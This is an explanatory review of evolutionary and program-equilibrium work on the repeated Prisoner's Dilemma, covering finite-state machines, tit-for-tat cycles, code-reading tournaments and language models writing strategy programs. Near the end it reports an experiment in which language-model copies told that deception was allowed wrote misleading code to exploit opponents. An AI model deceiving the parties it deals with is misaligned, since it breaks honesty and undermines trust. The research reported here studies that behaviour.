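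For example, a four-state machine could defect three times, then alternate between cooperating and defecting, and start again whenever its opponent departs from the pattern. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, two copies average 1 per round, while an unconditional defector gets 3 once every four rounds, or 0.75 on average. A larger machine could follow the pattern with the residents and cooperate fully with its own copy. It would enter the population under Binmore and Samuelson's rule. But if extra states reduce a machine's payoff, it would fail while rare, because nearly every opponent is a resident and it loses a little in each of those matches.

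Cooper and Volij reach very different conclusions partly because they define stability differently. Cooper uses neutral stability, which allows newcomers that do exactly as well as the residents to remain. A machine can therefore count as stable even if look-alikes that don't punish defection can join it and may later let defectors invade. Volij argues that the definition explains the whole difference. In his account, neutral stability allows a wide range of outcomes whether each extra state lowers a machine's payoff or only counts against it in a tie, while the stricter definition leaves only the unconditional defector in both cases.

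Van Veelen and García extended Cooper's result to matches that end at random. They also proved that if each state a program uses lowers its payoff, no cooperative equilibrium can resist indirect invasion, whereas no newcomer can invade unconditional defectors if its share of the population is below a certain threshold. In the version published in 2019, they report that average cooperation can lie anywhere from zero to the level reached without the penalty for states, depending on how small the penalty is and how large the population is. The proofs alone seem to imply that populations will spend nearly all their time defecting.

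In a finite population, a machine can spread by luck despite a tiny disadvantage that would be decisive in the theorems. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, as in van Veelen and García's simulations, δ is 0.85, and each state reduces a machine's payoff by 0.01. Grim trigger would need more than 9% of the population to take over from unconditional defectors directly. But a machine that starts by defecting and then copies its opponent's last move defects in every round against both unconditional defectors and itself, and earns only 0.01 less than the unconditional defectors do. If this machine drifts to a large share, a machine that always cooperates gets 0 against it in the first round and 3 in every later round, so cooperation can spread.

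A higher penalty for complexity makes this first step harder and cooperation easier to undermine, because the machines that undermine it usually have no more states than the residents and often have fewer. A larger population has a similar effect, since luck matters less relative to small differences in payoff. In the simulations, a penalty of 0.1 was enough to bring average cooperation close to zero when matches went on indefinitely.

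Reducing the payoff deducted for each state towards zero didn't produce full cooperation either, although Binmore and Samuelson's theorem might suggest that it would. When the deduction is that small, idle states barely lower a machine's payoff, so machines can keep punishments that they never use among themselves. Some of these machines cooperate only part of the time and respond to any departure from their pattern by defecting forever. A new machine can't find a way to do better without triggering this punishment.

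### Cycles when tit-for-tat has a price

A simpler group of models includes only the unconditional defector, tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator, and charges tit-for-tat a cost c. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2014), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and matches that never end. Let x, y and z be the shares of defectors, tit-for-tats and unconditional cooperators. Their average payoffs are:

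> defector: 5 − 4x − 4y
>
> tit-for-tat: 3 − c − 2x
>
> unconditional cooperator: 3 − 3x

Comparing these payoffs shows which type gains on which under replicator dynamics:

- Unconditional cooperators gain on tit-for-tats when x < c, because there are then too few defectors to justify the cost of a guard.
- Defectors gain on tit-for-tats when y < z + c/2.

All three types earn the same when the shares are c for defectors, ½ − c/4 for tit-for-tats and ½ − 3c/4 for unconditional cooperators. At c = 0.1, these shares are 10%, 47.5% and 42.5%. Garrabrant's game without PrudentBot has almost the same mix, with FairBots in place of tit-for-tats.

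The population doesn't stay at that mix. Linearising the equations at c = 0.1 shows that a small deviation grows by about 80% each time the population circles the mix. The cycles widen until defectors have nearly taken over and unconditional cooperators have almost vanished. Tit-for-tats can then recover only if their share is still above c/2. Toupo and colleagues found that without mutation the population ends in permanent defection for any positive c.

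Mutation can prevent this. If a fraction μ of tit-for-tat's offspring become unconditional cooperators, the replicator equation for tit-for-tat's share gains a final term, where f is tit-for-tat's payoff and φ is the population's average:

> dy/dt = y(f − φ) − μyf

This mutation can produce lasting cooperation, even though it replaces guarded cooperators with naive ones. The outcome depends on both c and μ. At μ = 0.03 and c = 0.01, the equations have a stable mix of about 18% defectors, 43% tit-for-tats and 39% unconditional cooperators. When c passes about 0.017, the mix becomes unstable and a small, stable cycle forms around it. As c rises further, the cycle grows and then breaks up, and almost every population ends in defection.

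Even where the mix or the cycle is stable, a population that starts with nearly all defectors stays that way. Toupo and colleagues found stable cycles for each of the six possible one-way mutations among the three types. In each cycle, tit-for-tats replace defectors, unconditional cooperators replace tit-for-tats, and then defectors return. Producing more unconditional cooperators can help, probably because defectors then return earlier, when many tit-for-tats are still left to stop them.

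*Evolutionary games on minimally structured populations* (Szöllősi and Derényi, 2007) reports a related effect. In a population divided into local groups with some mixing between them, a constant influx of defectors can sustain cooperation. The condition x < c suggests one way this could happen, since a steady supply of defectors stops unconditional cooperators from displacing tit-for-tats.

*Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) had earlier studied the three types in finite populations where each type could mutate into either of the others. The populations went through the same cycle but spent nearly all their time close to tit-for-tat, even though unconditional defection is the only strict equilibrium. Population size helps explain this. In Toupo and colleagues' version, tit-for-tats need a share above c/2 to displace defectors. At c = 0.01,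 that share is 0.5%, which is less than one member of a population of 100. Van Veelen and García point out that much larger populations rarely escape defection, and defectors are then the most common type.

García and Traulsen (2025) object in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that these three types are a biased selection. Two of them cooperate and only one defects, so cooperation has an advantage whenever selection is weak. When they included all the strategies that respond to the opponent's last move, cooperation still evolved but at a somewhat lower level. One added strategy, which cooperates once and then always defects, could be about as common as the unconditional defector. The larger set still excludes Tat-for-Tit, whose next move depends on its own last move as well as the opponent's. The models therefore don't test whether a machine that exploits unconditional cooperators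 would stop the cycle.

### Testing an opponent by playing it

In both machine games and program games, a type that exploits unguarded cooperators and cooperates with its own kind can keep defectors from entering the population after those cooperators. PrudentBot needs one more level of proof than FairBot to do this, whereas Tat-for-Tit has two states, the same number as tit-for-tat. If simplicity is measured by the number of states, a preference for simple machines therefore doesn't give tit-for-tat an advantage over Tat-for-Tit.

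The parallel does not extend to how a player finds out whether an opponent is naive. PrudentBot does so by proving how its opponent would treat DefectBot, which requires no defection. A machine observes only the history of the match. As Howard notes, the programs in Axelrod's tournaments could remember an opponent's earlier moves, which is very different from reading its code. A machine therefore has to defect to find out whether an opponent would tolerate a defection.

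The loss from that test depends on the opponent. Suppose the payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1, and a machine defects once against tit-for-tat and then always cooperates afterwards. It gets 3 and −1 in two rounds where steady cooperation would have earned 2 and 2, so it loses 2 points. Against grim trigger, the same defection earns 3 points and then at most 0 in every later round.

Tat-for-Tit is poorly suited to protecting a population of tit-for-tats because it doesn't return to steady cooperation with them after its opening test. If unconditional cooperators have a share z and the rest are tit-for-tats, a rare Tat-for-Tit averages 3z + 0.67(1 − z). This exceeds 2 only when z is above 57%, which is close to the 67% at which unconditional defectors can enter. In Garrabrant's game, with a penalty of 0.1 per level, PrudentBot can enter a population of FairBots once CooperateBots exceed 10%, because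 it cooperates with FairBot from the start.

Testing an opponent is also risky when nobody knows which machines are present. In *Games between Programs*, Wolfram played all 22 distinct machines with at most two states against one another in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with no penalty for extra states. Grim trigger had the highest average payoff, and tit-for-tat ranked far down the list. Grim trigger never exploits an unconditional cooperator, but after a single defection by its opponent, even one meant only as a test, it defects forever and gets the highest payoff whenever the opponent goes back to cooperating.

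## Tournaments and experiments with programs written by people and language models

Wolfram's tournament included every machine with at most two states, whereas a tournament of programs written by people includes only designs that somebody thought of and got working. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) describes a LessWrong tournament of the second kind, in which the programs could read each other's code and each pair played only once.

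### Twenty-one programs in 2013

Each entrant submitted one function in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp. The function received the opponent's code and had ten seconds to return "C" or "D". Payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. A program that crashed or ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent scored as if the program had defected, so failing on purpose was never an advantage. The top scorer won half a bitcoin.

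Each program played 20 matches and would have scored 40 if all the programs had cooperated, or 20 if all had defected. Margaret Sy won with 39. Her program ignored the opponent's code and chose at random, defecting 80% of the time. The second- and third-place programs also ignored the code and in effect tossed a coin.

Luck played a large part in this. Three entrants had submitted CooperateBots, which behaved identically but scored 24, 26 and 28. Another entrant, selbram, ran the tournament 100 more times and averaged the results:

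| Entry | What it did | First run | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with CooperateBots | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | Always defected | 34 | 36.2 |
| Margaret Sy | Defected 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| BloodyShrimp | Mostly copied a simulation of its opponent | 34 | 34.4 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a coin | 36 | 32.5 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a coin | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |

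Nobody deliberately submitted a DefectBot, but selbram's program, which was meant to cooperate conditionally, defected against everyone. As selbram explains in *All of selbram's Comments + Replies*, it copied a simulation of its opponent but also checked whether the opponent could reproduce its own code properly, to catch CooperateBots and random programs. The program came second in the reruns because so few opponents punished it for defecting.

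### What the CooperateBots were worth

A program that defected against all three CooperateBots got 9 points from them, and one that cooperated with all three got 6. The scores were close enough for those 3 points to matter. BloodyShrimp's program cooperated with all three, but if it had exploited them and nothing else had changed, it would have averaged 37.4 and come first.

Quinn's program gave up the same 3 points on purpose. Mennen's rules included a sample entry that cooperated if and only if its opponent would cooperate with a CooperateBot. Quinn wanted to trick programs that used this test, so the program cooperated with CooperateBots and defected against all others. Compared with selbram's constant defector, it got 3 points less from the CooperateBots but 0.9 more overall, so it must have gained about 3.9 against other programs.

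Most of the other entries cooperated with the CooperateBots at least some of the time. Each CooperateBot got 4 points from the other two and 2 more whenever another opponent cooperated, so an average of 26.1 points means that the other 18 entries cooperated with it about 61% of the time.

At least one entrant, nshepperd, deliberately chose not to exploit CooperateBots. The entry started as a variant of PrudentBot, but nshepperd dropped the DefectBot test because exploiting CooperateBots would have provoked programs that punish exploiters. This is the MamaBear argument, applied with a prize at stake, and it produced something like FairBot. nshepperd later thought the decision was a mistake, given that the field included three CooperateBots. The program had a worse problem, which was that it crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code, and it averaged 26.6.

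### Why people submitted simple programs

At least seven of the 21 entries ignored their opponent's code: the three CooperateBots, the three random programs at the top of the first run, and a fourth random program with disguised code. Simplicity was part of the reason, but it mattered mainly because entrants were short of time and skill.

The designer of one CooperateBot had simulated the strategies people were discussing before the deadline. Many of these strategies tested how an opponent treated CooperateBot, and CooperateBot itself did fairly well. The designer also wanted a baseline for judging the other entries, and didn't know Scheme well enough to write anything more complicated in time. Another designer had noticed that the public discussion was mostly about enforcing cooperation, and expected the clever programs to cooperate with CooperateBot but not with each other. A reply pointed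 out that people designing exploiters had little reason to discuss them in public.

More elaborate programs did somewhat better on average. The four entries that one reader picked out as much longer than the rest averaged 32.5 in the reruns, compared with 28.8 for the other 17. But one of the four, selbram's, played like a DefectBot despite its length, and Quinn's much shorter program beat all four. Another reader thought the people who worked hardest had planned for opponents who had also worked hard. Several entrants said they would have tested for random behaviour if they had expected so much of it.

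The winner-take-all prize also gave designers a reason to lower their rivals' scores. Quinn's program waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that simulated it twice ran out of time and got 0 instead of 1. The delay earned Quinn no points, so it would have been pointless if designers cared only about their own payoffs.

### Copying opponents that toss coins

Some of the 2013 entrants had discussed or written "mimics", programs that occasionally cooperate outright and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy what it does. Oesterheld later analysed this design as the ε-grounded FairBot. He got the tournament's code running again, and in 2018 he wrote up a test of his program in a transparent tournament, along with a Scheme version that can reproduce its own code.

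Suppose the mimic plays one of the simplest 2013 entries, which ignores all code and cooperates with probability q. The simulation and the actual match use separate random draws, so the mimic also cooperates with probability q, independently of what its opponent does in the match. If ε is tiny, the mimic's average payoff is 1 + q, while a DefectBot averages 1 + 2q against the same opponent.

| Opponents | ε-grounded FairBot | DefectBot |
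|---|---|---|
| Three CooperateBots | 6 | 9 |
| Two coin-tossers | 3 | 4 |
| One program that defects 80% of the time | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Total | 10.2 | 14.4 |

The ε-grounded FairBot falls 4.2 points behind DefectBot in these six matches. It gains 1 point on DefectBot for each partner that cooperates with it but would have defected against a defector, so it needs at least five such partners to catch up. It loses another point for every further opponent that cooperates with both. selbram had expected many more mimics and much more mutual cooperation than the field contained.

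Conditional cooperators did poorly in 2013 because a mimic treats naive and random opponents better than it has to, and a third of the field was naive or random. Their results don't show that defectors can exploit them, since a mimic loses almost nothing to a DefectBot.

### A limit of 240 characters

A later tournament came closer to testing simplicity because it limited programs to 240 characters of JavaScript. *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, organised by Isaac King on the prediction-market site Manifold, was both a contest and a betting market. Each match lasted between 1 and 100 rounds, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 averaged over the rounds. A program could see its opponent's code, its opponent's entry number and the history of the match, and it could run code to simulate its opponent.

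Even short programs were hard to get right. King disqualified eight of the 62 entries before play, mostly for interfering with variables outside their own code, and another 12 for errors during play. Each of the remaining 42 programs played all 42, including a copy of itself, so each would have scored 84 if all had cooperated and 42 if all had defected. The average score was 59.5.

Filan, who entered the tournament, recalled that many people looked for a particular string of text in the opponent's code and cooperated if they found it. He added that this doesn't quite make sense if you think about it, though he thought it was better than nothing when a program has little room or time for analysis. Three of the public entries show how it worked out:

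| Rule for cooperating | Score |
|---|---|
| The opponent's code doesn't contain "Math", which programs need for random numbers | 48.0 |
| The opponent's code is longer than 15 characters | 50.1 |
| The opponent's code contains "r = 1", the command to cooperate | 55.0 |

All three scored less than DefectBot, which got 57.0. Their checks can be exploited because a program can contain the right text and defect anyway. The winning program contains "r = 1" in a part that runs only after an error, so the last of these entries cooperated with it, and the winner defected and got 3 points. CliqueBot avoids this danger by requiring an exact match, but as a result it rejects nearly every other program.

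Text affected the scores of constant defectors too. A second DefectBot, with an extra command that didn't influence its moves, scored 61.1. It outscored the plain version partly because of the program that cooperated with anything longer than 15 characters.

### The winner was a kind of PrudentBot

Only one program, written by a user called Multicore, beat the 84 points that universal cooperation would have given. It scored 85.5. Before each move, it simulates what the opponent will do now and what the opponent would do in the next two rounds if it met defection. If the simulated moves are "cooperate, defect, defect", the program plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defects.

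This procedure distinguishes opponents that punish defection from those that don't, which is also the purpose of PrudentBot's DefectBot test. The winner cooperates with tit-for-tat and grim trigger and exploits CooperateBot. It tests its opponent in a simulation rather than in the match, so it keeps grim trigger's cooperation, which a single real defection would have ended.

CooperateBot came last with 42.3 points, which means that its opponents cooperated with it in about half of all rounds. But only two CooperateBots took part, so the winner gained just 2 points by exploiting them, and it finished more than 5 points ahead of the runner-up.

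Multicore got more help from what entrants called shills, programs that cooperate only with particular entry numbers. Four shills favoured the winning program, although Multicore hadn't arranged this. The entrant roma wrote three of the four to support a likely winner and then bet on it. If even one of the shills had defected, the winner would probably have fallen below 84. Multicore calculated that the top five would have finished in the same order without any shills. Filan realised only afterwards that the best plan might have been to submit programs that helped a favourite and then bet on it.

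### What a price per character would have done

The rules capped the length of programs but didn't penalize length below the cap, so nobody gained by writing a program of six characters instead of 240. Manifold's sequel raised the cap to 300 characters but also introduced three rounds of submissions, so comparing the two tournaments wouldn't isolate the effect of length. No study, with people or with language models, has run the same contest under different caps or penalties on length.

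However, the published code and scores allow a rough calculation. The table below subtracts a penalty for each character of code from the total scores of six Manifold entries. The "grim trigger with a list" cooperated with the tournament's original tit-for-tat, defected against the other early entries and played grim trigger against all the others.

| Entry | Characters | No price | 0.1 per character | 0.3 per character | 1 per character |
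|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multicore's winner | 240 | 85.5 | 61.5 | 13.5 | −154.5 |
| Grim trigger with a list | 63 | 74.9 | 68.6 | 56.0 | 11.9 |
| Grim trigger | 24 | 68.3 | 65.9 | 61.1 | 44.3 |
| Tit-for-tat | 43 | 66.2 | 61.9 | 53.3 | 23.2 |
| DefectBot | 6 | 57.0 | 56.4 | 55.2 | 51.0 |
| CooperateBot | 6 | 42.3 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 36.3 |

As the penalty per character rises, the leader changes from the program that exploits CooperateBots by simulation to the one that exploits them using a list, then to plain grim trigger, which never exploits them, and finally to DefectBot. Grim trigger leads these six programs at any penalty between about 0.17 and 0.63 per character. The list is useful only to someone who has already seen the other entries. Without the program that uses it, grim trigger overtakes Multicore's program at a penalty of about 0.08.

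In this field, a moderate penalty on length would have favoured a naive conditional cooperator, and a high one would have favoured defection. No length penalty would have put CooperateBot first, because DefectBot is just as short and scores 14.7 points more. The main weakness of this calculation is that it holds the field fixed. Entrants facing a length penalty would have written other programs, and if most of them had chosen grim trigger, CooperateBot would have done much better.

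### Language models as readers of code

Language models write working code quickly, which can remove one of the obstacles that the human entrants faced. They can also read an opponent's code without a formal proof or an exact text match. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this ability on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A model read each strategy's code and predicted whether the strategy would exploit CooperateBot, an unconditional cooperator, by defecting in any of ten rounds.

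The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names and comments were missing, and 84% of the time when the researchers also replaced every variable name with a meaningless string. Such changes would defeat CliqueBot and most of the text checks in the Manifold tournament. Like the simulators of 2013, the models had more trouble with programs that use random numbers.

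Conditional cooperation can work without perfect accuracy. A FairBot could use a language model instead of a proof checker and judge both cooperators and defectors correctly with probability a. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a DefectBot averages 1 + 2(1 − a) against this FairBot, while two such FairBots, each cooperating with probability a, average 1 + a. Cooperation therefore scores higher when a is above two thirds. At 85% accuracy, the DefectBot gets 1.3 and the two FairBots get 1.85 each.

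This assumes mistakes happen at random. A designer who found code that the model always misreads could exploit the program every time, much as Quinn's program exploited a predictable test. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. Later ones are probably more accurate, but they may also be better at writing misleading code.

### Programs that became simpler without a price

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language models write programs to play against each other. They gave each copy of the model Kimi-K2 one of three instructions: to maximise payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to do so with deception where it helps. In each of ten stages, two copies each wrote a new Python program, and the programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Before writing its next program, each copy saw its opponent's previous one and the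 results so far. The researchers ran every pairing ten times.

Over the ten stages, the programs became steadily simpler by two measures, the number of independent paths through the code and the estimated mental effort needed to understand it. The early programs often analysed the opponent's code, but later ones mostly reacted to the opponent's moves instead, as tit-for-tat does. Variants of tit-for-tat were nearly optimal and hard to exploit.

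The programs became simpler even though the models faced no penalty for complexity, because simple reciprocity was enough. In a second game, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player who takes a coin of the opponent's colour gains 1 point, and the opponent loses 2. The programs for this game grew more complex until shortly before the end, because they had to plan routes and predict where the opponent would go.

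The move towards tit-for-tat was also a move towards leniency, since tit-for-tat doesn't exploit unconditional cooperators. But Kimi-K2's training data certainly included tit-for-tat, and in a ten-round game a program can respond to behaviour without reading any code. A one-shot game has no history to respond to, so the result is only weak evidence about whether models would arrive at FairBot or PrudentBot.

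All three types earned the most against the copies that had been told not to exploit anyone. Those copies lost only a moderate number of points to the other two types, because they often wrote defences against tricks they had seen in the opponent's last program. The copies with permission to deceive tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones that regularly wrote misleading code, but they didn't do much better than their opponents.

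When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner applied replicator dynamics to the average payoffs, the Prisoner's Dilemma had two stable outcomes: a population of only the non-exploiting type and a population of only the deceptive type. The starting mix determined which one the population reached. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over whatever the starting mix. The researchers suggest that the non-exploiting type survived in the Prisoner's Dilemma because tit-for-tat is both cooperative and easy to write, while a good cooperative program for the Coin Game is harder to write. That would mean simplicity helps cooperation, but the two games differ in many other ways, and each of the three types is an instruction from which a model wrote many different programs.

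An experiment could test exploitation directly by giving a language model the code of a naive program and seeing what program it writes in reply. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that could do this. A language model repeatedly rewrites one program as a best reply to another program's code, using scores and automatic tests for errors as feedback. Lin and colleagues tried the procedure on coordination games and on a task in which players gather food together, but not on CooperateBot, against which the best reply is to defect.
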